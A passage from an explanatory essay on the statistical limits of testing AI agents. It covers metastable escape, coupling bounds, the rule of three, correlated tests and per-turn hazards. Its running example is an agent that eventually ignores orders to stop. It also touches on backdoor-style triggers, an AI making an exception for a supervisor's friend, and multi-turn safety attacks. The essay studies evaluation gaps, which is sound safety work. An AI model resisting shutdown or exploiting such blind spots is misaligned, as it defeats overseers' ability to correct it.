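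These conditions do not require an energy barrier or a reversible process. One example is a pack of cards shuffled by repeatedly moving the top card to a random place. Every order is equally likely in the long run, so no order has a higher or lower energy than another. Yet the time until a large, well-shuffled pack reaches one particular order has a nearly exponential distribution, because the shuffling removes the influence of the pack's earlier order long before that particular order comes up.

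For reversible processes that start in their long-run distribution, Fernandez and colleagues quote an earlier bound on the error in the exponential law. If the relaxation time is a thousandth of the mean escape time, the true survival probability never differs from the exponential by more than 0.001.

It is harder to say whether a language model meets these conditions. Its context has a maximum length, so the number of possible contexts is finite, though enormous. But a conversation may still be changing in character at its last turn as text accumulates, and users do not choose their messages by fixed probabilities, so the hazard could rise or fall as the conversation goes on. The assumptions are easier to defend from one task to the next if an agent starts each task with an empty context, keeps no notes or other changes from earlier tasks, and receives the same kind of task throughout.

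## Why no test of fixed length can separate stable from long-lived

In a test of 1,000 steps, the three-state agent will probably halt at every order, although it is certain to refuse eventually. An agent that never refuses would pass the same test every time. A short proof shows that reading the record more closely before any refusal, for example by counting how often each agent argues or timing how soon it returns to normal, can do little to help a tester tell the two apart.

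### A twin that never escapes

This metastable agent could have a stable twin that behaves the same way in the normal state. When strained, the twin stays strained with probability 0.5 instead of 0.499 and never escapes.

Suppose both agents start in the normal state and use the same random number, between 0 and 1, at each step. When they are strained, a number below 0.5 returns both to normal, and a number between 0.5 and 0.999 keeps both strained. Their records are identical until a number above 0.999 comes up while they are strained. The metastable agent then escapes, and its twin stays strained. Mathematicians call this way of running two random processes together a coupling.

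A test is any rule that assigns a verdict of "metastable" or "stable" to a record of T steps. It can make two kinds of error, which textbooks such as *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) call type I and type II. A type I error, or false alarm, is a verdict of "metastable" for the stable twin. A type II error, or miss, is a verdict of "stable" for the metastable agent. Their probabilities are α and β respectively.

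For any set R of possible records, let M(R) be the probability that the metastable agent produces a record in R, and S(R) the same probability for the stable twin. The total variation distance between the two agents' records is the largest difference that any choice of R can give:

TV = max |M(R) − S(R)|.

It is 0 if the two agents produce every record equally often, and 1 if no record could come from both. Let p(T) be the probability that the metastable agent escapes within T steps.

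**Theorem.** The total variation distance between records of length T is p(T), and every test has α + β ≥ 1 − p(T).

The proof takes three steps:

1. Take any set R. In every coupled run without an escape, the two records are identical, so either both are in R or neither is. M(R) and S(R) can therefore differ by at most p(T).
2. Let R be the set of records that contain an escape. Then M(R) = p(T) and S(R) = 0, so the difference reaches its limit and TV = p(T).
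3. Now let R be the set of records on which the test reports "metastable". Then α = S(R) and β = 1 − M(R), so α + β = 1 − (M(R) − S(R)), which is at least 1 − p(T).

The metastable agent, with escape rate λ, has not escaped by time T with probability at least e^(−λT), so the two error probabilities sum to at least e^(−λT). For a mean escape time of 51,100 steps and a test of 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 0.98.

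A tester who ignored the record and tossed a coin would have two error rates that add up to 1. If the two agents are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2, which is 49% here, compared with 50% for the coin toss.

### What the best test looks for

The simplest test labels a system "metastable" if the record contains an escape and "stable" otherwise. It never labels a stable system metastable, and it labels a metastable system stable with probability 1 − p(T). No test has a smaller sum of these two error probabilities.

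Other features of the record carry a little information. When strained, the metastable agent stays strained at the next step with probability 0.499, compared with 0.5 for its twin. A typical record of 1,000 steps contains about ten steps on which the agent stays strained, so the metastable agent is about 2% less likely than its twin to produce such a record without an escape. Timing the recovery is no more useful, because each step multiplies the influence of the starting state by 0.489 in one agent and 0.490 in the other.

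A tester who wants to miss the metastable agent only 5% of the time, with no false alarms, needs e^(−λT) to fall to 0.05. That takes ln 20 (about three) mean lifetimes, or roughly 153,000 steps. At one order a minute, the test would last 106 days. Tolerating false alarms hardly shortens it. If the tester also reported "metastable" on a random 5% of clean records, she would still need about 150,000 steps.

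The proof uses only the fact that the twin copies the agent until the agent escapes. It therefore applies to any metastable system and any test, including one in which the tester chooses each message based on earlier replies. But if she finds messages that push the agent towards escape, p(T) rises and the bound falls.

Statisticians call this kind of argument Le Cam's two-point method. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, applies it to AI models that misbehave only when an input contains some trigger. If a fraction ε of test inputs contains the trigger, a tester must draw about ln(1/η)/ε inputs independently to reduce the probability of never drawing one with the trigger to η. For η = 5% that is about 3/ε, the same factor of three as for the agent. The trigger can be something nobody is hiding, as in one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car whose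 tests rarely included snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly.

This result concerns rare inputs and doesn't depend on time, since the first test input could contain the trigger. A metastable agent, by contrast, can receive the same order at every step and still fail only after many steps. The same arithmetic applies to both because each test reveals the failure only if a single rare event occurs.

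### The order of the choices

A tester who knows the escape rate can choose a test long enough to detect it, but for any length she fixes in advance, some escape rate is low enough that the test will probably miss it. The table varies the probability that a strained agent escapes and holds fixed the probability that an agent becomes strained.

| Chance of escape when strained | Mean escape time (steps) | Smallest sum of errors, 1,000-step test | Steps needed for a 5% miss rate |
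|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,200 | 0.83 | 15,600 |
| 0.001 | 51,100 | 0.98 | 153,000 |
| 0.0001 | 510,100 | 0.998 | 1.5 million |
| 0.00001 | 5.1 million | 0.9998 | 15.3 million |

For any escape rate λ > 0, a long enough test almost always succeeds, so every row of the table has a finite entry in its last column. But the table can be extended to ever smaller rates, and no single length works for all of them. Whatever length T is chosen, the test does hardly better than a coin toss at some rate λ > 0. Testing can therefore detect metastability, but testers cannot be sure that a test is long enough, because the length needed depends on the rate they are trying to find out.

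### Refuting stability and proving it

No finite record can prove that the agent never escapes, because the metastable agent can produce any escape-free record that the stable twin can. A single escape would disprove the claim, since the stable twin never escapes.

*The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) gives a general account of this asymmetry. It defines a hypothesis as verifiable if some method eventually accepts it when it is true and never accepts it when it is false, and as refutable if its negation is verifiable. Someone watching an unknown program run can verify that it will halt, by seeing it halt, but can't verify that it never will. Similarly, someone watching an agent can verify that it will escape, but not that it never will.

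Tests on random data are held to a weaker standard, which allows a small chance of error. Genin and Kelly's example is the hypothesis that a coin is exactly fair. Enough tosses will expose any given bias, but no number of tosses can establish that the bias is exactly zero, since a small enough bias would produce almost the same results. Permanence is the same kind of hypothesis, with λ exactly zero. Genin and Kelly show that, under mild conditions, a test of such a point hypothesis cannot guarantee a higher chance of detecting that it is false than its chance of a false alarm. The table illustrates this for the agent, as the advantage over a coin toss shrinks towards zero from row to row.

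A tester can still reach the right belief eventually if she believes that the agent is stable until she sees it escape, and from then on believes that it is metastable. She is right from the start if the agent is stable, and right after the escape if it is metastable. But until she sees an escape, she cannot know whether one is still to come.

Refutation also depends on recognising an escape. In the story of the AI that made an exception for its supervisor's friend, ordinary tests did not detect the escape. If the record does not show the escape, the total variation distance can only be smaller than p(T), and testing does even worse. The timing of an escape does not help to explain it either. *Two mathematical tools to analyze metastable stochastic processes* (2012) shows, for one standard model of a noisy particle, that if the particle starts from its quasi-stationary distribution, when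 it leaves is independent of where it leaves.

### Simulations that only seem to have converged

Statisticians face the same difficulty when they use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method of sampling from a distribution too complicated to sample directly. They build a Markov chain whose long-run distribution is the target they want to sample, and run it until they think it has converged. If the target has two separate regions of high probability, the chain can stay in one for a very long time, like the particle in the double well. Here the statistician wants the chain to cross, but she still has to interpret a record in which a rare event has not occurred.

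The usual checks compare the chain with itself or with other chains. R-hat compares the variation between several chains with the variation within each, and is close to 1 when the chains agree. The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws would be as informative as the chain's correlated ones. Common rules of thumb require R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 200. Matsui Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, ran four chains for 20,000 steps each on a target with two equal, well-separated humps, and started all four in the same hump. Over 30 repetitions, every chain missed half of the target, yet the largest R-hat was 1.0023 and the smallest effective sample size was 4,858.

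*Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018) reports the same failure for an improved version of R-hat, which indicated that five trapped chains had converged after 4,100 steps. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) teaches the general rule that such checks can reveal a lack of convergence but cannot guarantee convergence, just as finite tests can refute stability but cannot prove it.

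Estimates can be unreliable even when a test records one or two switches. *Overlap, Not Moments* (2026) tested a chain that switched regions with probability 0.0002 per step, or 1.6 times on average in 8,000 draws. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it only about 50% of the time. At a switching probability of 0.01, they contained it 93% of the time.

Adding more checks of the same kind does not produce a guarantee either. Matsui Smola considers a list of m checks, each of which compares the average of some quantity with its correct value. Shifting probability between m + 2 separate regions of the target, while keeping the m averages unchanged and the total probability at 1, means solving m + 1 linear equations in m + 2 unknowns. Such equations always have a nonzero solution, so some wrong distribution passes every check exactly. Matsui Smola then constructs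 a chain that starts from such a distribution, moves steadily closer to the target without ever reaching it, and passes every check at every step. The remaining error may become tiny, so although the result rules out a certificate of convergence, the estimates may still be good enough to use.

A check can catch a trapped chain if it uses information from outside the record. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) describes four chains that passed the standard checks although they were all stuck in the same region. A tool by Dixit and Roy that also uses the formula for the target distribution indicated that the chains had missed 88% of it. Statisticians usually have such a formula, at least up to a constant factor. Testers of an AI agent have no formula for where its behaviour could end up.

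### When the tester can read the rule

The two agents have different transition tables, so anyone who could read the tables could tell them apart without running either agent. In a large system, even reading the transition rule may not be enough. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, considered a tester who has a complete description of a chain's transition rule and a correct upper limit on its convergence time. The tester only has to decide whether the chain is close to its long-run distribution by time t or still far from it at some later time.

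Checking whether a Markov chain has converged is provably hard, whatever method is used. If the chain starts from a given state, the problem is at least as hard as any in a class called SZK, which computer scientists believe includes problems that no algorithm can solve in a reasonable time in general. If the chain may start anywhere, the problem is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution. Without the limit on the convergence time, it is PSPACE-complete, which is thought to be harder still.

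The proof of the coNP result uses a simple random walk that may contain a trap. Each state is a setting of n true-or-false variables, and at each step the walker stays put half the time and otherwise flips one variable. At any setting that solves a given formula, the walker almost always stays put, which makes that setting a trap. If the formula has no solution, the walk has no trap and converges in roughly n log n steps. If it has a solution, a walker that starts there stays for far longer. Deciding whether the walk converges quickly therefore requires deciding whether the formula has a solution. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible settings.

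These are worst-case results, and many chains, including the three-state agent, are easy to check. But a language model resembles the hard cases in one respect, since its weights are a compact rule that governs an enormous number of possible contexts. Access to the weights may help a tester, but the theorem about the twins gives no reason to assume it will be enough.

### What a single path can reveal

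Under suitable assumptions, one record alone is enough to compute an interval that contains a chain's mixing time with a chosen probability, as Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015) showed in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*. The mixing time is how long the chain takes to come close to its long-run distribution from any starting state. For a system with two basins, it depends mostly on the slow crossings between them. The interval narrows as the record grows.

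The method requires a finite chain that is reversible and ergodic. An ergodic chain can get from every state to every other. If "escaped" is on the list of states, this assumption excludes both the stable twin, which can never get there, and the metastable agent, which never comes back. The method can therefore measure how slowly a chain moves between states if the tester already knows that it moves between them, but it cannot determine whether escape is possible.

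Even with these assumptions, the record has to be long enough to include the rare states. Hsu and colleagues proved this with another pair of twin chains. Each has a common state and a rare one, and they differ only in what they do after visiting the rare state. If the chance of moving to the rare state is π at each step, a record that starts in the common state and is shorter than 1/(4π) steps has at least a 75% chance of missing the rare state. No method can reliably use such a record to tell the twins apart.

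If a chain has many states, the record may have to include repeated visits to every one. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the task is intractable for very large chains unless the tester can assume some special structure. A conversation with a language model fits their conditions badly because the context grows with every turn, so the same state does not recur and the process would look quite different run backwards.

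The problem becomes much easier if the tester can put the chain into any state and watch what it does next. For the three-state agent, she could create the strained state, give one order, and then start again. About 3,000 such orders would reduce the miss rate to 5%, compared with 153,000 orders in an ordinary run. But she would have to know that the strained state matters and how to produce it.

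### The comparison with the problem of induction

The theorem may look like Hume's problem of induction. A finite number of halts cannot prove that an agent will always halt, just as a finite number of sunrises cannot prove that the sun will always rise. The comparison is correct as far as the asymmetry between proving and disproving is concerned. That asymmetry holds for any claim about all future observations, and metastability adds nothing to it.

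But Hume's argument applies equally to ten halts and to ten million, whereas the theorem's conclusion depends on the length of the record. An unbroken record of length T is strong evidence against escape rates well above 1/T and almost no evidence against rates well below it. A developer can compare T with the period for which she means to use the agent. Metastability also gives her a reason to take seriously the possibility that the behaviour will end, since systems that stay in one state for a long time and then leave it are common in physics and need no contrived change in the laws of nature.

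Astronomers expect the sun to rise because their theory of how the Earth rotates implies that a sudden stop is extremely unlikely, not because they have counted past sunrises. We have no comparable theory of the agent's behaviour. Such a theory could put an upper limit on λ without waiting for escapes. *Emergence World* (2026), which proposes a platform for studying groups of AI agents over long periods, argues that short observation alone cannot close the gap between evaluation and deployment unless early behaviour predicts later behaviour. The three-state agent's early behaviour predicts almost nothing about its later behaviour, but some systems may give more warning.

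The theorem rules out proving that λ is zero, but a failure-free record may still show that λ is probably below some positive value, which could be all that a developer needs. The theorem also applies only to records of behaviour. Srivastava calculates what a tester gains from a probe, which reads from a model's internal workings whether the trigger is active. Suppose that the probe is right 90% of the time, whether or not the trigger is active, and that the tester has samples of the inputs the model will meet in use. About 15,400 samples are then enough to estimate the risk to within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence, however rare the trigger was in the original tests. The calculation assumes that someone has already built the probe and measured its accuracy, which would require examples of the trigger at work.

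## What a record without failures establishes

Suppose a tester runs an agent in n separate sessions, orders it to stop in each one, and sees it stop every time. If every session carries the same probability p of failure, and no session affects another, the agent produces a clean record with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can then reject every value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

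(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The exact solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives for medical trials. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Ten thousand sessions without a failure put the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000 sessions, with 95% confidence. An agent that failed at that rate would still fail about 300 times in a million sessions. Lowering the limit to one in a million requires about 3 million clean sessions. The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above the limit would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, since that also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test.

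Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age. If an agent received an order to stop in only 200 of its 10,000 sessions, the upper limit on how often it ignores such an order is 3/200, or 1.5%.

When a trial reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a grader misses half of an agent's failures, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate doubles, from 3 to 6 in 10,000. Sessions of 20 turns without a failure put a limit only on the chance of a failure within 20 turns.

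### Forecasting from past survival

A developer may prefer a forecast to a limit, and want to know how likely the agent is to keep going without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answer this with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each failure rate λ was before the test. If every λ was equally plausible and the system then runs for a time t without failing, the updated density of λ is t·e^(−λt). The probability of surviving a further time s is the average of e^(−λs) over that density:

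∫ e^(−λs) · t·e^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + s), for λ from 0 to infinity.

When s equals t, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a year without failure has an even chance of running another year without failure, and a one in ten chance of running nine more. An engineer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must already have observed a billion such hours. The updated density puts 95% of its weight on rates below 3/t, so with this prior the Bayesian answer agrees with the rule of three.

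But treating every rate as equally plausible is strange, because it puts nearly all the weight on rates so high that the system would fail at once. Littlewood and Strigini admit that the assumption is unrealistic. Other priors can lead to very different forecasts from the same record. The table gives the probability that three people with different priors would assign to an agent's next million sessions all being clean.

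| Belief about p before the test | Forecast before the test | Forecast after 10,000 clean sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 50% that p is zero, otherwise every value is equally likely | 50% | 99.99% |
| 50% that p is zero, 50% that it is one in a million | 68.4% | 68.6% |

The second person becomes almost certain because she expects any imperfect agent to fail often enough for 10,000 sessions to reveal a failure. The test hardly changes the third person's mind because he suspects a long-lived metastable agent. His case is the Bayesian form of the previous section's impossibility result.

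Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example with a standard family of priors. After t hours without failure, the probability of surviving a further s hours is ((b + t)/(b + t + s))^a, where a and b represent the engineer's prior beliefs. She sees 1,000 clean hours and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of lasting a million more. She can if a = 0.11 and b = 837, but those values mean she already gave it a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began. Larger values of a require a prior chance even closer to 50%. The test therefore raises her confidence by at most 4.2 percentage points in these cases, and the rest has to come from somewhere else.

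### What software engineers concluded

By 1993, civil aviation required some equipment to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one in 30 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. The mean time to failure at that rate is about 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait 1.1 million years, on average, for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Supporting the same failure rate with the rule of three would require a failure-free test three times as long.

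Engineers also repair the faults they find, and they hoped to predict reliability by extrapolating from the improvement. In the data that Butler and Finelli used, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across six programs, the time to find the last bug that had to be repaired ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

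The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so later repairs take longer and improve reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only a further long run without failures can show that it hasn't. A developer who retrains a model after each failure faces the same difficulty, and arguably a worse one, since retraining may change behaviour that has little to do with the failure she meant to fix.

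Littlewood and Strigini went through the other evidence that might supply the missing confidence:

- A developer's track record adds a little. If a method has produced n adequate products out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one is adequate is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody had a good measure of similarity for software.
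- A proof that a program meets its specification can be mistaken, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality.
- Simple designs and small changes to trusted ones make faults less likely, but don't yield a number.
- Engineers test a bridge under heavier loads than it will meet in use. Software usually has no equivalent of load, because it fails on particular combinations of events.

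Combining these sources supports a somewhat stronger claim than any one of them does, but in their view the claim is still too weak for the most demanding uses. They preferred to design systems so that no single program had to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for example, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, which forced designers to add separate safety mechanisms.

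These arguments need adjusting for AI agents. The impractically long test times come from aviation's requirement of one failure in a billion hours and from equipment that engineers could seldom afford to copy more than ten times. A model is cheap to copy. If a session takes a minute, 3 million sessions take 5.7 years on one copy but about two days on a thousand. Orders to stop are also rare in ordinary use, so testers can give them much faster than they would normally occur. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, a failure could be expected within 16 days of testing, even at aviation's required failure rate. They set this case aside because flight software receives ten or more inputs a second.

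In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could establish, although others often credited them with one. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible. This made doubts that more tests cannot remove more important, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the "oracle", the person or program that judges each output, judges correctly.

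### Prompts from one team and runs of one model

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a team writes 100 prompts, runs the agent 100 times on each, and sees no failures in the 10,000 sessions. It reports a limit of 3 in 10,000, but that limit applies only to the failure rate on those 100 prompts. Now suppose the agent always ignores an order to stop in some share q of real situations. Even if the team drew its prompts at random from real situations, it would miss all of these with probability (1 − q)¹⁰⁰, so the limit on q is about 3 in 100. Repeating each prompt helps detect failures that happen by chance in a given situation, but it doesn't help with situations the team never tried.

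Teams seldom draw prompts at random. People who work together share ideas about how an agent might resist correction, and they often write one prompt by varying another, so an agent that handles one is likely to handle the other. Runs of one model are also alike because they use the same weights, and at a sampling temperature near zero a second run on the same prompt is almost a copy of the first. If the team drew a new situation at random for every session, the outcomes would be independent for that model, even though every session used the same weights. A claim about the developer's next model would still rest on a sample of one model.

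Having several teams write the prompts may help less than one would expect. Software engineers tried a similar approach, in which separate teams wrote the same program and the versions voted. Butler and Finelli show why this was attractive. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the probability that the vote goes wrong within an hour is about one in 100 million. If independence is not assumed, the probability could be anything up to about one in a hundred.

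Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams never influence one another, because some inputs are harder than others. One version's failure on an input suggests that the input is hard, so the next version is more likely to fail too. Teams of prompt writers may well be similar, often failing to imagine the same situations. A developer who uses one model to check another model's actions faces the same risk.

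### When more clean tests lower confidence

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculated what happens when an assessor is only fairly sure that her tests are independent. They used a model in which each test can depend on the one before. It has two parameters, the probability p that a given test fails and the probability c that a failure follows a failure. The probability that n tests all pass is

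(1 − p) · (1 − (1 − c)p/(1 − p))^(n−1).

If c equals p, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If c is larger, failures and successes both cluster. At c = 0.99, failures come in runs of 100 on average, and 10,000 clean tests only put p below about 3 in 100. At c = 1, all the tests have the same result. A system with p equal to one in 10,000 then passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999, so tests after the first add no information.

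The assessor does not know c. Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference. She states only the few beliefs she can defend, and the method finds the prior consistent with them that gives her the least confidence. Suppose she needs p to be below one in 10,000. Before testing, she is 75% confident that p is no more than one in 100,000, and she allows a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. The table works through a simple version of this case. In the last column, she is instead 75% confident that the system has no faults.

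| Clean tests | Certain that tests are independent | 5% doubt | 5% doubt, possibly no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 40,000 | 99.1% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99.99% | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 0.07% | 94% |

With the 5% doubt, her confidence peaks at about 90% and then falls sharply. A good system that fails independently once in 100,000 tests has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million, while a bad system whose tests are perfectly correlated will almost certainly pass them all. Past a certain length, a clean record is therefore better evidence of a faulty test than of a reliable system. The tests may be too easy, for example, or the oracle may be missing failures.

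The collapse depends partly on the least favourable prior, which assigns all of the doubt about correlation to bad systems. If the assessor thought correlated tests were equally likely for good and bad systems, her confidence would eventually return to the 75% she began with rather than fall below it.

The last column does not collapse, because a system with no faults can pass any number of independent tests. In their second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao accept that a simple reactor protection system might have no faults, but they rule this out for self-driving cars, whose software relies on machine learning. The same presumably applies to a language model. In one of their examples, for a system that must have some faults, an assessor who assumes independence can be 99% confident after 100,000 tests without a failure that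 p is below 4.7 in 100,000. If she allows even a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the limit rises to one in ten.

A few failures can help such an assessment. Perfectly correlated tests would either all succeed or all fail, so a single failure among many successes rules out perfect correlation. The assessor's confidence in the system can then approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of successful tests required. This works only if her initial confidence in the system outweighs her suspicion of correlation. Otherwise, Salako and Zhao find, a few isolated failures leave her with no confidence, however many successes follow.

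Testers of an AI agent can check some of these explanations without waiting for a real failure. They could run the same prompts on a model deliberately trained to ignore orders to stop. If the oracle reports no failures for that model either, the agent's clean record is very weak evidence that the agent will stop when ordered to.

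## Whether many short tests can replace a long one

A tester with a thousand copies of an agent can collect a million turns of conversation in an afternoon, even if no conversation lasts longer than 20 turns. How the hazard changes during a conversation determines whether a developer can count all of these turns as evidence about an agent meant to work for 1,000 turns at a stretch.

Let H(T) be the hazard added up from the start of a run to time T. One run of length T is clean with probability e^(−H(T)), so N independent runs of that length are all clean with probability e^(−N·H(T)). A single run of length NT is clean with probability e^(−H(NT)). If the hazard is a constant λ, both exponents equal −λNT, and only the total test time matters. The two probabilities agree for every N and T only if H grows in proportion to time, which means the hazard is constant.

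A metastable system has a constant hazard if it starts from its quasi-stationary distribution, but tests usually start somewhere else. The three-state agent starts in its normal state and cannot refuse the first order, because it must become strained before it can refuse. The table divides the same 153,000 orders into runs of different lengths.

| Orders per run | Number of runs | Chance of seeing no refusal |
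|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 76,500 | 47% |
| 10 | 15,300 | 9% |
| 100 | 1,530 | 5.3% |
| 153,000 | 1 | 5.0% |

This agent's relaxation time is 1.4 steps, so many runs of 100 steps are nearly as good as one long run. But if every run began with the agent already strained, the agent would refuse the first order in one run in 1,000, and a tester who took that rate for the long-run hazard would overestimate the hazard by a factor of about 50.

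### How molecular simulation pools time

People who simulate molecules have a way to pool time correctly. A simulation of moving atoms advances by about a femtosecond per step, and the atoms may need a billion steps or more to rearrange themselves. Each step depends on the one before, so a thousand processors cannot simply take a thousandth of the steps each. In 1998 the physicist Arthur Voter proposed parallel replica dynamics, which works as follows:

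1. Follow one copy of the system until it has stayed in the same basin for a chosen settling time. If it leaves earlier, start again in the basin it enters.
2. Make N copies and run each one separately inside the basin, replacing any that leave, until they are close to independent draws from the quasi-stationary distribution.
3. Run all N copies until the first one escapes. If that takes a time t, advance the simulation's clock by Nt and continue from the place that copy reached.

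The shortest of N independent exponential waits with rate λ is also exponential, with rate Nλ, so multiplying it by N gives the same distribution as a single copy's wait. The first copy to leave also takes a representative route, because the time and place of an escape are independent if the system starts from its quasi-stationary distribution. Claude Le Bris, Tony Lelièvre and colleagues later proved that the error from too short a settling time shrinks exponentially as that time increases, at a rate set by the difference between the speeds of settling and escaping.

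A tester of language models could copy the method by letting each conversation settle and counting only the turns after that. But she would need to know how long settling takes, and if it takes longer than her conversations last, she would have no turns to count. A conversation may also keep changing and never settle, whereas the rules governing Voter's atoms stay fixed.

### A hazard that starts late

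Suppose the hazard is zero for the first 50 turns of a conversation and 1% per turn afterwards. A tester who runs 10,000 conversations of 20 turns will never see a failure. If she pools the 200,000 turns and applies the rule of three, she puts the hazard below 1.5 in 100,000 per turn and predicts that at most 0.15% of 100-turn conversations will fail. The true share is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Six conversations of 100 turns would have had a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

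Her mistake was to extrapolate to longer conversations. The test does support the claim that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 conversations fail within 20 turns, and a developer who ended every conversation at that point could rely on it.

One long test also cannot replace many short ones when the hazard falls during a conversation. If the hazard is 1% per turn for ten turns and zero afterwards, nearly one new conversation in ten fails, but a single conversation of 100,000 turns still has a 90% chance of being clean.

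The average hazard can also fall even if no conversation becomes safer. Suppose one conversation in ten has a hazard of 10% per turn and the rest have none. The average starts at 1% and drops to about 0.13% after 20 turns, because most of the vulnerable conversations have already failed. Mixing conversations with different constant hazards can only make the average fall, so a rising average is better evidence that something changes within conversations.

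### What can change during use

Several things can change slowly while people use an AI agent:

- **Context length.** Text accumulates, and compaction may then remove some of it.
- **Stored memory.** An agent that keeps notes begins each session with whatever earlier sessions left behind. Tests that begin with empty notes do not include this.
- **Retraining.** A developer who updates the weights has a new model, and the clean record belongs to the old one.
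- **Tasks.** People tend to hand over larger jobs as their trust grows, as Yue did when she moved her agent from a small inbox to her real one.
- **Other agents.** If an agent works with other agents, their messages become part of its input, and their developers may change them without notice.

The agent's context and notes are part of its state, so a long enough test can include their effects. Retraining, new tasks and new partners change the rules for how that state changes. A tester who keeps the training, tasks and partners fixed can run the agent for as long as she likes without learning what changing them will do.

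### Hazards measured in conversations

Researchers have begun to measure how the hazard changes from turn to turn, though the three studies here concern consistency and safety, not corrigibility. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, tested nine models on 700 questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they challenged it up to eight times, for example with an emotional appeal or a claim of expertise. They counted a conversation as failed at the first wrong answer. The data cover 36,951 turns.

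Li and colleagues tried out a warning system on 140 conversations, 88 of which failed within the eight rounds, at round 5.7 on average. If the hazard, meaning the chance of failing in a round after surviving the earlier ones, had been constant, the 88 failures would have come at about round 3.9 on average. The hazard therefore seems to have risen, as Li and colleagues also conclude, unless the more effective challenges tended to come late. A tester who stopped after three rounds and assumed a constant hazard would have predicted too few later failures.

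The hazard was also higher when a user's message differed sharply in meaning from the one before. It was lower when more change had accumulated over the whole conversation, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that models adapt. That interpretation is doubtful because vulnerable conversations drop out early, and those that last longer have more time to accumulate change. Li and colleagues also report that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change typically survived only 4.2 rounds, compared with nearly eight in the low-risk group, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

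In earlier experiments, which Li and colleagues summarise, Philippe Laban and colleagues found that models perform worse over several turns than on single-turn tasks. The models drew conclusions too early and then relied on their own wrong intermediate answers. This is evidence about competence rather than corrigibility, since a model that has lost track of a task may still stop when told to. But it suggests one way a hazard could rise, because an early mistake stays in the context.

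In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied safety in two small models that accept images as well as text. Their test set contains 3,227 dialogues of up to ten turns. In their survival analysis, a dialogue fails at the first turn that an automatic judge scores below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. With the original models, the share of dialogues still safe fell below half on several of the five parts of the test set. Versions that Hu and colleagues had trained against multi-turn attacks stayed safe longer on all five.

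They also found that models trained for safety on single prompts did much worse in dialogues. One passed 82.5% of single-turn tests but only 36.7% of multi-turn ones. A constant hazard per turn could explain the whole drop, without the hazard rising as the conversation goes on, because a longer dialogue gives a model more chances to fail. The dialogues averaged 6.3 turns, and a model that passed each turn independently 82.5% of the time would pass six in a row only 32% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the two kinds of test used different prompts and different pass marks.

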